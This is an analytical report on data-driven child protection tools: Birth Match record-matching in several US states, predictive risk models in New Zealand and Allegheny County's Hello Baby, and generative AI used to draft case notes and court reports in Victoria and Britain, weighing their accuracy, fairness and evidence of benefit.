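Parents can refuse to let the caseworker in. If the caseworker does not suspect abuse or neglect, the department records its attempts and assesses the children as far as it can. If the caseworker suspects either, the department must make a formal report and call the police if a child seems to be in imminent danger. After three failed attempts to reach a family, staff look for new contact details in its food and cash benefit records, ask the hospital, relatives and former service providers, and send a certified letter. They may close the case only after taking these steps.

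The policy describes this as prevention, meant to keep families together and out of protective services. Yet it tells staff to enter "child protective services" as the purpose of the referral and "Risk of Harm" as the type of maltreatment. The match prompts a caseworker's visit, but the decision to take custody depends on what the caseworker finds. If the forms show that the baby is safe, the department must offer whatever services the family needs. If they show that the baby is unsafe, it must take custody and go to court at once, or seek the parents' agreement to a voluntary placement.

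### Missouri: an emergency with no reporter

Missouri's Birth Match took effect in August 2021. Under the Missouri Children's Division's staff memorandum, *Birth Match Program* (2021), a parent with a past termination of rights is matched only if the state's registry also has a finding of abuse or neglect against them from the past ten years. The match also covers people in the registry who committed one of a list of crimes against a child in that period. The list is much longer than Maryland's and ranges from murder and rape to possession of child pornography.

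After staff verify a match, the hotline unit creates a "newborn crisis assessment". Missouri designed this procedure for hospital workers who were afraid to send a baby home. In those cases a caseworker can ask the doctor or nurse what caused the concern, but after a match, according to the memorandum, there is no reporter to ask.

The agency treats the match as an emergency. A caseworker must ensure the baby's immediate safety unless the caseworker and a supervisor decide within three hours that immediate safety is not a concern. That decision makes the response less urgent, but they cannot dismiss an accurate match. The parents can decline services if the assessment finds no danger. Otherwise, staff can arrange a safety plan at home or a voluntary placement, or ask a court for custody.

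Because the referral contains no allegation, staff have trouble explaining why they have come. The agency gives them a script that includes the line "We are here to assess your family for services". Staff must also protect each parent's privacy from the other. If the match concerns the father's child protection history, the caseworker cannot tell the mother what he did, although she may be the person best placed to protect the baby. Maryland, however, allows disclosure without consent if it would let the other parent substantially reduce the risk.

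Missouri at first sent a milder referral for prevention services if it had already assessed the baby for another reason, such as exposure to drugs. In a practice alert, the Missouri Children's Division (2022) said it would send every match as a crisis assessment, so that it could track the results and make sure caseworkers discussed the parent's history. The division's *Child Welfare Manual* (2026), revised in June, still includes Birth Match.

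| | Michigan | Maryland | Missouri |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far back the match looks | No time limit | Ten years | Any termination, but the finding or crime must fall within ten years |
| What staff decide before contact | Whether the match is accurate | Whether it is accurate and whether a ground for screening out applies | Whether it is accurate and how urgent it is |
| What an accurate match requires | A full investigation | A home visit and an assessment | A newborn crisis assessment |
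| What staff decide after contact | Whether harm is threatened and the baby is safe | Whether the baby is safe and what services to offer | Whether the baby is safe and what services to offer |
| Removal without the parents' consent | Staff petition, and a court decides | Staff can take custody but must go to court at once | Staff ask a court for custody |

New York City had a stricter removal policy but no automatic match. According to Data-Smart City Solutions, under a 2008 rule the city investigated whenever a baby was born to a family with another child in state-supervised care, and the baby could stay at home only if a senior official approved. Caseworkers found these families through their existing cases. A birth match, by contrast, can automate the start of a case and still leave the decision on removal to human judgement.

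### How many families the match finds

A match adds most when the agency does not already know about the baby. *Child Welfare Birth Match* (Shaw and Barth, 2019) reported that about 30 percent of matched cases in Maryland already had an open case. The agency contacted the other 70 percent because of the match.

Cohen obtained later figures directly from the states and found a larger overlap. Between half and two-thirds of matched children already had an open investigation or case. The table gives Cohen's figures for fiscal 2019, with matches counted by infant and the other columns by family or case.

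| | Matches | Investigated or assessed because of the match | Received services | Had a child removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 1,188 | 484 | 49 | 24 |
| Texas | 1,138 | 302 | 70 | 28 |
| Maryland | 243 | 89 | 4 | Not given |

The two Maryland estimates may differ because they cover different years or because of what the state counted as an open case. On either estimate, Birth Match finds a substantial number of babies whom the agency would otherwise have missed. In Michigan, though, only about one investigation in ten led to a case for services and one in twenty to a removal.

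Low numbers like these could mean that the match sends caseworkers to many safe homes, or that caseworkers overlook danger when they get there. A former manager of Michigan's child protective services believed the second explanation. He reviewed 105 Birth Match cases from 2011 and 2012 and found that investigators had confirmed threatened harm in only about a quarter of them. 6.5 percent led to a court petition, compared with 4.5 percent of all investigations at the time. He concluded that investigators often failed to consider how serious the earlier maltreatment was or whether the parent had benefited from services.

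He may have been right about those investigations, but the low petition rate does not prove it. In 105 cases, 6.5 percent is about seven petitions, only two more than the ordinary rate would produce. The families investigated because of a match are also a selected group, because Michigan does not open a second investigation if it is already investigating a family over the new birth, and those families probably included many of the most worrying ones. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to follow the babies whose cases the agency closed and see how many came to harm.

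No state appears to have published such a study. Shaw and Barth wrote in 2019 that Maryland was examining the long-term effect of the visits. Shaw repeated the sentence in *Using Administrative Data to Protect Newborns* (2021), an abstract for a conference talk that was later withdrawn. Lanier and Gibbs interviewed state officials responsible for Birth Match and found little or no ongoing evaluation. The officials were not sure whether the policy prevented maltreatment. Each state had designed its own procedure because there was no common manual.

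Maryland could provide a better test. When it extended the period covered by the match from five years to ten, it began to visit parents who had lost their parental rights between five and ten years earlier. Researchers could compare injuries treated in hospital among babies born to such parents before and after the change. Maryland has few matches, so they would need several years of records.

### What the base rate implies

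Supporters often point out that child protection agencies already knew many of the families in which a child has died. The Chronicle of Social Change's *Federal Commission Right to Raise Flags on New Parents* reports that the federal commission put the share at at least half. The share of families known to an agency who later lose a child is far smaller, because so many families have such contact and so few children die.

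The rate given earlier is 23 maltreatment deaths per 100,000 infants. If babies with a parent on the list faced ten times this risk, about one in 435 would die without help. Michigan's 484 investigations would reach roughly one such baby a year, and the visit would still have to prevent the death. The other 483 families would be false positives if the only aim were to prevent maltreatment deaths.

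The tenfold figure is invented because nobody knows the real one. Shaw and Barth, who support the policy, say that no national data show how many infants died or suffered serious abuse at the hands of a parent with an earlier termination. Lanier and Gibbs agree that earlier contact with child protection raises the risk of a fatal outcome, but found no evidence that a termination identifies the families at highest risk.

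A fair assessment of Birth Match should also count injuries and serious neglect, which are less extreme but more common. By that measure, many more visits could be worthwhile. Michigan found threatened harm in a quarter of investigations, but that figure is not a good substitute for this count, because a caseworker can base the finding partly on the history that produced the match.

### Transparency and accountability

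Lanier and other colleagues had judged Birth Match against ethical principles from business and computer science before the interviews with Gibbs. They concluded that existing programmes seemed to lack important elements of transparency and accountability.

The rule, like Michigan's checklist, is simple enough for a parent or lawyer to check. The weaker points are how names get on the list and what the programme achieves. Michigan's instructions for adding a name by hand require staff to give a specific reason, but they don't mention notifying the person or allowing an appeal. The person could learn of the decision years later, when a caseworker comes to ask about a new baby.

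Accountability is also poor, and a supporter's evidence backs the critics' complaint. Michigan officials had to create new tables to answer Cohen's questions. Matches had fallen by more than half between fiscal 2019 and 2021, to 515, and officials seemed unaware of the drop and could not explain it. They should have noticed such a large drop in an automatic system. Faulty data could have caused it, in which case the agency may have missed hundreds of babies it had promised to check.

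Cohen recommends publishing the results, reviewing cases and adopting Birth Match in every state. Lanier and Gibbs would first find out whether it works, begin with small pilots and involve the affected families in the design. Their order makes more sense for a state that has no programme yet. In states that already have one, both recommendations start with finding out what happened to the babies.

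Neither kind of review has established whether Birth Match produces racial disparities. Officials told Lanier and Gibbs that they knew about such disparities in child welfare but had not looked for them in Birth Match. Like the risk scores, the match can carry over any unfairness in past decisions. Cohen argues that Black families' greater involvement with child protection is proportionate to their rate of maltreatment. States could at least check whether caseworkers find danger equally often when they visit matched Black and white families.

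### False positives and parents who have changed

The Chronicle of Social Change published a defence of the policy, arguing that saving a child from serious harm should take precedence over a family's distress at an unnecessary visit. That is persuasive if the visit is brief and often prevents harm. But *Equity Concerns and Recommendations to Support Fair Practices* (2025), from the Network for Public Health Law, cites Human Rights Watch interviews in which parents described investigation and monitoring as invasive and humiliating. A caseworker's arrival days after a birth must be especially frightening for a mother who has already lost a child to the state. Lanier and Gibbs ask whether the benefits outweigh this extra surveillance of vulnerable families, but nobody can answer that without evidence of the benefits.

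Another objection is that birth match can flag parents who have changed. A woman might lose her parental rights at 20 because of an addiction and have another baby at 32, after years without drugs. Maryland would not match her, because the termination is more than ten years old. Missouri would not either, unless the registry held a more recent finding. Michigan would investigate her, and she would need evidence that she had overcome the addiction. Any treatment programme she attended may have closed or destroyed its records by then.

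Barth recognises that many mothers in this position were victims of circumstances beyond their control and deserve a fresh start. He thinks this calls for a fair assessment of how the mother is doing now, but does not justify ignoring the likelihood that the baby will need help or protection. He adds that the harms young children suffer from dangerous parenting are "very tangible".

This is a good argument for looking at the family's present life, and a parent's history is relevant. But the argument does not settle how far back the match should look or whether the visit should be an investigation. Texas looks back only two years, and its fatality review team failed to persuade the agency to extend this to five. A shorter limit spares more parents who have changed but misses more who have not. Nobody has published data showing how many years it takes for the risk to fall close to that of other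 families.

The match also misses dangers that a person could easily see. Data-Smart City Solutions points out that it checks only the parents on the birth record, so it can overlook a violent partner who lives in the home. It also fails when a child is born in another state or at home without a birth certificate. An agency that relies on matches still needs neighbours, nurses and relatives to report what they see.

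A less intrusive response would reduce the harm done by false positives. The same record match could prompt an offer of help that parents were free to refuse, which is closer to how voluntary programmes for newborns work. That might suit the mother who has been sober for years, but it would be a weak safeguard for a baby whose father had killed another child. A state could reserve the compulsory visit for parents with the most serious histories and offer help to the rest.

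## New Zealand and Hello Baby: predicting risk in order to offer help

New Zealand's government and Allegheny County both sought to use predictions from public records to identify families with young children and offer them help. Parents could refuse this help, whereas Birth Match sends a caseworker whether or not the parents want one. New Zealand abandoned the idea before using it, but Allegheny's programme, Hello Baby, has run since September 2020.

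### New Zealand's plan

*Governing by Algorithm* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022) traces the plan to a 2011 discussion paper in which the government argued that help reached children too late and that agencies wasted money on families who did not need it. The Ministry of Social Development commissioned a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who later led the design of Allegheny's hotline score, to find out whether the ministry's records could be used to identify children at risk. In October 2012 the government announced that it would develop and trial a model to alert professionals to these children's families.

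The team used records of 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006 whose families had received a welfare benefit before the child turned two. They were about a third of all children born in that period. The model used 132 variables, such as how long the caregiver had spent on unemployment benefit and whether the caregiver's partner had a criminal record. It estimated the chance of a substantiated finding of maltreatment before the child's fifth birthday. It produced a new score whenever the family's benefit record changed, for example when a partner moved out, so a rising score could show that a family's situation was getting worse.

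The area under the curve was about 76 percent. Among the tenth of children with the highest scores, 48 percent had a finding by age five, compared with about 2 percent in the lowest tenth. The team suggested offering intensive help to the top fifth, who made up about 5 percent of all New Zealand children. Of the children in that fifth, 37 percent would go on to have a finding.

The team put the cost of preventing one case at $48,000. It assumed that help would cost $8,210 per family and prevent 46 percent of the expected cases, or about 17 for every 100 families. The 46 percent figure came from the Nurse Family Partnership, an American programme in which nurses visit low-income first-time mothers. In their 2025 paper on Hello Baby, Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that recent versions of that programme have not reproduced the long-term effects of the early ones. If the help prevented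 only 10 percent of cases, preventing each one would cost about $222,000, even if the model's predictions were just as accurate.

### Dare's conditions and Keddell's objection

Tim Dare, the philosopher who later co-wrote the ethical review of Allegheny's hotline score, assessed the New Zealand model in 2013. Dare had ties to the team, whose original report, *Vulnerable Children*, lists him as its ethics specialist.

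Dare (2013), in *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, concluded that the model was justified if the government addressed 17 recommendations. As in the later Allegheny review, Dare thought the alternatives were probably less accurate, so the ethical task was to reduce the harm done by mistakes. Dare compared the model with the PSA test for prostate cancer, where a false positive leads to a risky biopsy. A mistaken offer of help would do less harm if the family could refuse it, if only a few trained staff knew the score, and if contact with flagged families looked much like contact with everyone else.

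Dare also drew on John Stuart Mill, who held that the state may act to prevent harm before it happens but should interfere with liberty as little as possible. If voluntary help works, compulsion is not justified. Dare worried that stigma could cause some of the harm the model predicted, by putting more pressure on parents who already faced prejudice for living on benefits.

Emily Keddell, a social work scholar at the University of Otago, objected to the outcome the model predicted. In *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems*, Keddell (2016) argues that a substantiated finding depends partly on who gets reported and who investigates. Families on benefits meet more officials who might report them. Keddell cites a study in which social workers read the same case descriptions and reached different conclusions depending on their general attitude to removing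 children.

The findings also combine different kinds of harm. Of 19,623 substantiated findings in one year, only 30 percent concerned physical or sexual abuse, and the rest concerned neglect or emotional abuse, which are harder to define. A warning sign for one kind of harm may be irrelevant to another, so a model that combines them may rely on what the families have in common, such as contact with public agencies. The ministry's second model, which covered all births, is consistent with this. Its strongest predictors were time on a benefit, a parent's own childhood contact with the child protection agency, and earlier findings about other children in the family. Of the 5 percent of children with the highest scores, 31.6 percent had a finding by age five.

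Keddell accepts that poverty raises the real risk of abuse, but thinks agency records exaggerate the link. For Keddell, this was a reason not to use the model to pick out individuals. Vaithianathan and colleagues later found that a model trained on New Zealand child welfare records also predicted deaths and other harm to mothers and children. This finding suggests the score reflected some real danger, although it can't show how much of a family's score came from closer official attention.

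### The study that the minister stopped

In November 2014 officials sent their plan for the next stage to Anne Tolley, who had been minister for social development for two months. They proposed scoring a group of children at birth and following them for two years to see whether those with high scores came to harm. If staff gave a child extra help because of a high score and the child did well, nobody could tell whether the prediction was wrong or the help had worked.

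Tolley thought officials meant to withhold help from children in danger. "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats", she wrote on the briefing paper. She halted the study, along with work on using the score to sort incoming reports, and had the paper published with her comments on it. The press reported the story in July 2015.

Dare replied that the children would have received the same services without the study. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin agree that the ministry never intended to withhold services. But Tolley's reaction points to a difficulty, because once officials have a list of babies at high risk, leaving it unused is a choice, even if nobody loses a service. Researchers could have avoided part of the problem by testing the model on more groups of older children, whose outcomes were already known. If there were too few places for all high-scoring families, they could also have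 randomly chosen which families to offer help and compared the results.

Tolley later described a deeper worry about an official having to tell a family at the door that the government understood they had "a propensity for violence" and wanted to protect the children. Brendan Boyle, the ministry's chief executive, thought the ministry should have won the support of social workers and the public earlier. The ministry may also have lacked the staff to help everyone the model flagged. According to the blog Reimagining Social Work, Vaithianathan said the decision not to use the tool as intended was unethical.

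### How Hello Baby selects families

Allegheny County began discussing a preventive model in 2015. In about half of the county's cases where a child had died or nearly died from maltreatment, nobody had ever referred the family to child protection. Only 15 percent of babies received any preventive service, and most families in home-visiting programmes were not among those with the greatest needs.

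Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) describes how the selection works. Parents hear about the programme at the hospital or from a doctor, and receive a postcard at the hospital and another at home. They then have two weeks to opt out. If they don't, the county runs the model four to six weeks after the birth.

The model uses 59 pieces of information from birth records, child protection files, courts, the county jail, juvenile probation, and homelessness and housing services. *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado, 2020) reports that the model leaves out race because race did not improve the predictions and community members feared bias. The model also leaves out Medicaid medical records, because the county has no equivalent records for people with private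 insurance.

The result is a score from 1 to 20, which determines how actively the programme approaches the family. The cut-offs below come from Lysy's *Hello Baby*, which retells a federal report on the programme.

| Tier | Families | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Everyone with a newborn | Website, telephone line and text messages from volunteer mentors |
| Family Support | Score of 17 or 18, and hospital referrals | Contact from a neighbourhood family centre, which can arrange home visits, child care and other help |
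| Priority | Score of 19 or 20 | A team that includes a social worker, for up to three years, with help such as emergency rent, transport and treatment |

At first only a score of 20 qualified a family for the Priority tier. The county widened the tier after finding that families with a score of 19 had similar characteristics. The main provider for this tier is Healthy Start, a community organisation. Its staff receive names and contact details but not scores.

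### The barrier between help and investigation

The county has pledged never to use the Hello Baby score to screen or investigate reports of maltreatment. It says it does not keep the score and that child welfare staff cannot see it. If someone later reports the family, the hotline runs a separate model.

Caseworkers may still guess that a family scored highly if they learn that it takes part in Hello Baby, although parents and hospitals can also request help without a high score. The county expected about 40 percent of Priority families to have an open child welfare case when the baby was born. *Child Welfare Status and Hello Baby Involvement* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020) states that refusing help or dropping out must not affect such a case.

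Critics doubt that the barrier will last. NCCPR (2022), an advocacy group opposed to needless removals, points out that the same department runs both Hello Baby and child abuse investigations. It quotes Michael Veale, one of the county's ethics reviewers, on "function creep", the gradual expansion of a system's use beyond its original purpose. The county responded to a reviewer's concern by making its pledge public, which is a useful safeguard. But a future director could withdraw the pledge more easily than a legislature could repeal a law, and would be most tempted to do so after the death of a baby whose family had scored 20.

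### What the score can find

Vaithianathan and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 13,155 births that they had not used to build it. The area under the curve was 93 percent, far above the figure for the hotline score, but the two figures come from different populations. Most newborns' families have little in their records to suggest danger and are easy to rank as low risk, whereas the hotline score covers only families that someone has already reported.

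Among the 5 percent of families with the highest scores, 19.9 percent of the babies entered foster care before age three, accounting for 54.1 percent of all such removals. (The paper sometimes swaps the technical names for these two figures.) About four in five flagged families therefore still had their babies at that age. Some of these errors are unavoidable when 5 percent of families are flagged, because only 1.8 percent of all babies were removed. Even a perfect model would be right about only 36 percent of the families it flagged.

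Removals are official decisions, so the researchers also looked at deaths and near-deaths from violence, accidents or maltreatment. These were 5.5 times as common in the top 5 percent as among other children. Simpler ways of choosing families did much worse. The ratio was 3.3 for teenage mothers and 2.8 for a random group of families on Medicaid. The 2020 report gives rates for each tier as the county first defined it, which imply these approximate numbers of children:

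| Original tier | Births, 2012–2015 | Deaths and near-deaths per 1,000 | Number of children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 2,626 | 8.0 | 21 |
| Family Support | 13,130 | 3.8 | 50 |
| Universal | 36,764 | 0.6 | 22 |

The Priority tier contained the children at greatest risk, but more than three-quarters of those who died or nearly died were in the other two tiers. A programme that helped only the Priority tier would miss most of these children.

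### A warning from medical records

Less informative data worsen the trade-off between flagging too many families and missing too many children. Pac, Glied and colleagues (2026), in *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, tried to predict maltreatment from medical bills alone, to help doctors decide whether to report a concern rather than to screen every baby. They compared 13,429 children in New York State whose records contained a code for suspected or confirmed maltreatment with 37,086 similar children without one. The model's area under the curve was only 62 percent.

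Pac and colleagues report a sensitivity of 98.5 percent and a specificity (the share of unaffected children whom the model correctly leaves unflagged) of 9.5 percent, but the paper has probably reversed the two figures. As published, they would mean that the model catches nearly every case by flagging nearly every child. Since 26.6 percent of the sample had a maltreatment code, they would also give an overall accuracy of 33 percent. Swapping them gives 75 percent, which is the accuracy the paper reports.

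The table shows the results each version would give for 10,000 children if 3.7 percent had a maltreatment code. That is the share in the 365,598 births from which the researchers drew their sample.

| | Figures as published | Figures swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Children with a code whom the model flags | 362 | 35 |
| Children with a code whom it misses | 5 | 332 |
| Other children flagged by mistake | 8,718 | 144 |
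| Share of flags that are correct | 4% | 20% |

Neither version would be much use for offering help to a whole population, because the first would hardly narrow the list of families and the second would miss nine in ten of the children it was meant to find. The numbers might differ in real screening, since the researchers matched children of similar backgrounds, which made the task harder. Both versions support their conclusion that medical claims alone are not accurate enough to replace human judgement.

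### Whether the help works

Hello Baby's data are much more informative, but finding the right families is useful only if the programme helps them. No published study shows that Hello Baby has reduced maltreatment. The county says on its web page, *Hello Baby*, that it will provide an impact evaluation when one is available. In 2025 Vaithianathan and colleagues described evaluation as "clearly the next step".

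Earlier research gives limited reason for optimism. Vaithianathan and colleagues cite a review of randomised trials in which only two programmes significantly reduced maltreatment, and neither was designed for families with problems as complex as those in the Priority tier. Hello Baby's staff have also struggled to reach families. Contact details were often out of date, and some families had not responded three months after a referral.

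A presentation by Allegheny County (2024) outlines an evaluation that would compare children born before and after the programme began, including those whose parents declined help. This avoids comparing willing parents with unwilling ones, but the pandemic and other changes could affect the results. Comparing families with scores of 18 and 19 would help with this, because they have similar risks but receive different offers. The planned outcomes are confirmed maltreatment and foster care, so if home visitors report harm that nobody would otherwise have noticed, the programme could look ineffective even while it protects children. Hospital records of injuries would help with this problem.

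### What a mistaken offer costs

Vaithianathan and colleagues say that a false positive is "unlikely to be harmful" to a family. They see the main drawback as the risk that a family with greater needs may miss out on a place. A family that would never have lost its child may still need the help. Within about three years, 39 percent of the original Priority group faced at least one of four serious problems: a child welfare case, homelessness, or the mother's jailing or death.

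This is a strong argument about the offer itself, since a parent can ignore a phone call about free nappies, but the county has already used the family's records by then. It runs the model unless a parent opts out, and a mother in a shelter with a newborn may not read a postcard in time to do so. The model also draws on the father's court and jail records, although the notice goes out through the mother's maternity care. Supporters reply that the county already holds the data, that parents can opt out, and that nobody receives services without agreeing to them. They add that parents would otherwise usually have to disclose the same troubles to a stranger in a long questionnaire. Asking for permission before running the model would respect parents' choices better, but the program would probably miss some of the families in most difficulty.

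Stigma is harder to avoid once a parent asks why the programme has called. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives outreach workers an honest answer, that a model estimates how likely the family is to be involved with child welfare in the future. Parents may hear this as an accusation. The universal tier makes the call less stigmatising because every new mother hears about Hello Baby, so a call does not by itself single her out. Dare recommended something similar in New Zealand.

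Refusal should carry no penalty, and the county says that it will never report a family just for declining. However, a refusal may still influence a caseworker who already has an open case and knows about the offer. Persistence can also turn an offer into pressure. One provider told the federal evaluators that staff struggled to decide how long to pursue families who had not responded, because they had to show their funder that they had made every effort.

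The largest risk to families comes from accepting the visits, because home visitors must report any maltreatment they observe. The county itself says that taking part "possibly" makes a report more likely. Suppose a mother whom the model has wrongly flagged accepts visits, and one day the visitor finds the heating off and little food in the house. The visitor may arrange emergency money, or may decide that this is neglect and call the hotline. A neighbour with the same problems but no visitor would not be subject to that decision. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledged in 2023 that new mothers often hesitate to seek help if they think it could bring in child welfare.

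Supporters cite research suggesting that any increase in reports from closer observation is small and does not outweigh the benefits of prevention. The county has also trained Healthy Start's staff to avoid unnecessary reports. Some reports will protect a child, so the duty to report is worth keeping. But the research predates Hello Baby, whose own preventive benefits remain unproven. The county could publish how many participating families its visitors report and what investigators find. It could also have visitors explain this duty before a parent agrees to the first visit.

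Seeing a flag as a benefit also affects how the county judges racial fairness. The original Priority tier included about 10 percent of babies who were not white and 3 percent of white babies. This difference directs more support to groups with greater needs if the programme helps, but adds to an existing burden if it mainly exposes families to reports. The developers chose a standard suited to a benefit, under which flagged families of different races should face similar risks. The results were mixed by that standard. About 40 percent of flagged white families and 38 percent of other flagged families had one of the four serious problems. However, 25 percent of flagged white babies entered foster care, compared with 16 percent of other flagged babies, so flags were more often mistaken for families who were not white when measured by removal.

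### Families with few public records

A model built on public records can also miss families who need help. New Zealand's first model covered only families on benefits, so it left out 17 percent of the children with confirmed maltreatment by age five. Dare recommended including as many children as possible and keeping referrals from doctors and other professionals.

Hello Baby covers every birth in the county, but it has much more data on some families than others. A couple who have just moved from another state may have no local history. About one birth record in eight lacks information about the father. Excluding Medicaid records also limits the data. The county lists untreated mental illness and addiction among the root causes of maltreatment, but the model has no treatment records for anyone, and untreated problems would leave few such records anyway.

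A midwife can fill some of these gaps by referring a mother who seems overwhelmed, and the mother can ask for help herself. In October 2023 the county added a second algorithm that scores families as soon as a hospital refers them, without waiting for the birth record, so they get help sooner. But a mother with severe depression and no public record could still score low. The nurse who referred her would have better information, so staff should be able to offer the Priority service on the nurse's judgement alone.

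## Case notes and court reports written with generative AI

Generative AI, software that writes text in response to an instruction, can influence a child protection case without producing a score or a match. It can turn a recording of a home visit into a case note, summarise a long file or draft a court report. A worker then signs the text, and later readers take the wording as that worker's own judgement.

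Suppose a caseworker makes an audio recording of a visit to the six-year-old who came to school hungry. The mother says there was nothing for dinner twice last week, and the child stops talking when the mother's boyfriend walks in. An AI tool might write that the mother "reports occasional difficulty providing meals", which is roughly accurate but vaguer and milder than what she said. The note also leaves out the child's silence, because the recording doesn't show who had just entered the room. Unless the caseworker adds it, the manager who decides whether to keep the case open will not know about it.

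### A court report in Victoria

The best-documented case comes from Victoria, Australia, where a child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court in about September 2023. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), investigated the case and describes it in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). The court report concerned a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already removed the child under interim orders and needed the report to decide on longer-term protection.

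The report described the father's use of a doll for sexual purposes, but a later passage treated the same doll as a strength of the family because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". The department responsible for child protection told OVIC that the wording was far too positive about the adults and understated the risk. This could have led the agency to do too little to protect the child.

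The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. The worker also claimed to have removed names first and checked the results. OVIC did not accept the claim about names, because colleagues had described the worker entering clients' names while showing them the tool, and names appeared often in the passages that seemed to come from ChatGPT. OVIC concluded that the worker had probably disclosed names and sensitive details about the child, the parents and a carer to OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT. Nobody could confirm this, because an employer cannot see what staff type into their own accounts.

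The team manager reviewed and approved the report. About a week later, on the day of a hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed its strange language and poor risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. According to OVIC, the errors did not change any decision about the child.

The lawyer had two advantages that readers of other reports might not have. The report still included the facts about the doll, so the contradiction was visible. If ChatGPT had left out the doll, the report would have been more consistent and more misleading. The prose was also odd, with American spellings, inflated phrases and some sentences that made no sense. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, and a current one would be much less likely to describe the doll as something positive, but its prose would also give a lawyer fewer reasons to check the report closely.

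### What the regulator found and ordered

The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year. It found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them, including in case notes, risk assessments and court reports. The count is rough because the unit's work had other weaknesses and reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether software or poor practice was to blame.

One suspect passage praised a mother's "unwavering dedication". Another described a filthy home in novelistic detail, including the empty pizza boxes and the smell of the bins. A parent who wanted to dispute the second passage would need to know which details the worker had seen and which, if any, ChatGPT had added. The reviewers thought none of these documents distorted the risk as badly as the court report did, and OVIC agreed after reading nine examples.

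Nearly 900 employees across the department, almost 13 percent of its workforce, opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The department's chief information officer emailed them to ask how they used generative AI tools, and ten replied.

OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two privacy principles, which required it to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. At the time of the incident, the department had general policies on technology and privacy but no rules on generative AI. It later issued guidance, but OVIC decided that the risks in child protection were too great for guidance alone. It ordered the department to ban child protection staff from using generative AI tools, block 15 named tools as well as Microsoft 365 Copilot, and watch for new tools. The department also had to report four times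 on how well these measures worked.

The department accepted that it had breached the principles but called the case "an isolated incident". That is hard to reconcile with 100 suspect cases, even if nobody proved that ChatGPT was involved in each one. The department also said that OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI for sensitive work, although OVIC had found such use in the court report.

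OVIC's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) restated the findings and the order, which required the blocks to stay in place until 5 November 2026. Neither OVIC nor the department appears to have announced what has happened since. OVIC had said it would consider lifting the blocks earlier if the technology or the department's safeguards improved, but only on "the highest standards of verifiable evidence".

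OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), revised in June, tells agencies not to use public tools for decisions or assessments that may affect people. The rules are looser for tools that an agency buys and runs inside its own systems. But OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) treats a summary of facts or evidence as an earlier step in a decision if it significantly influences the result. An agency that calls its tool an administrative aid must therefore still consider whether the tool's summaries influence decisions.

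The guidance gives an invented example in which an official asks an AI tool to cut a 20-page complaint to two pages. The complainant wants $20,000 in compensation, but the department that receives the summary offers $1,000 because the harm seems trivial. When she reads the summary, she believes it left out crucial allegations and played down what she suffered. The official sent the summary on despite having read the full complaint before asking for it to be summarised.

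### AI note-taking in British social work

British councils have adopted these tools quickly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and data, found 85 local authorities using AI transcription in social care, according to the campaign group CARE (2026). The tools include Minute, which the government's AI unit developed, and Magic Notes, from the company Beam (Parker, 2025, *Transcribing trust*). They transcribe a conversation and can then summarise it or draft a document from it.

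Social workers have welcomed AI note-taking tools, although many distrust other uses of AI. Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues (2024) interviewed social workers in the UK, all of whom opposed automated decision systems. Note-taking tools probably seem different because they appear to leave the decision to the worker.

The institute's main study draws on interviews with 39 social workers and managers in adult and children's services, across 17 authorities in England and Scotland. CASCAIDr (2026) dates the interviews to between spring and autumn 2025. Workers said the tools saved time on administration, helped their relationships with clients and improved their work-life balance (Information for Practice, *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*, 2026). These are good reasons to want such a tool, especially in an overstretched service. But interviews cannot show how much time a tool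 saves once workers have checked its output. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) reports that checking time varies hugely between workers.

The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study as finding that social workers accept full responsibility for the text but disagree about how reliable the tools are and what human checking should involve. Among the tools' errors, CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. In a child protection file, such a warning about a mother could count against her long after the visit.

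AI can also cause a subtler problem by changing someone's words. If a child says "he squeezes my face" and the tool writes that the child described rough handling, the child's own account is lost. Social workers and employers raised concerns about such changes in *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence*, research for the profession's regulator in England. Many were also unsure how they could use AI in practice because there was no national framework. The Ada Lovelace Institute has since called for clear guidance on AI in statutory processes, according to Social Work Today's *‘Biased outputs’ and ‘hallucinations’* (2026).

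Councils have mostly evaluated whether AI transcription tools make staff more efficient, and have paid less attention to how the tools affect the people in the records, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. A council could therefore judge a tool a success even if families' records got worse.

### A summary that arrives before the evidence

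After a home visit, a caseworker can compare the AI's note with their own memory. Checking is harder when the software summarises documents that the reader hasn't yet seen. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which decides whether to bar people from working with children or vulnerable adults, now uses AI this way. Its cases concern workers and volunteers, not parents, but its staff also have to find signs of danger in long referrals.

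Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, describes the tool using a transparency record that the DBS published in October. When a caseworker first opens a referral from the online portal, the tool attaches a summary that cites the original documents. About 16 caseworkers handle some 1,200 referrals a month, or three or four each per working day. They must still review the evidence, and they make every decision.

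The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and finally on about 140 real cases. It lists over-reliance as a risk and plans to limit it with training, management oversight and mandatory review of the source material. Automated checks also compare the summary with the passages the software retrieved from the file.

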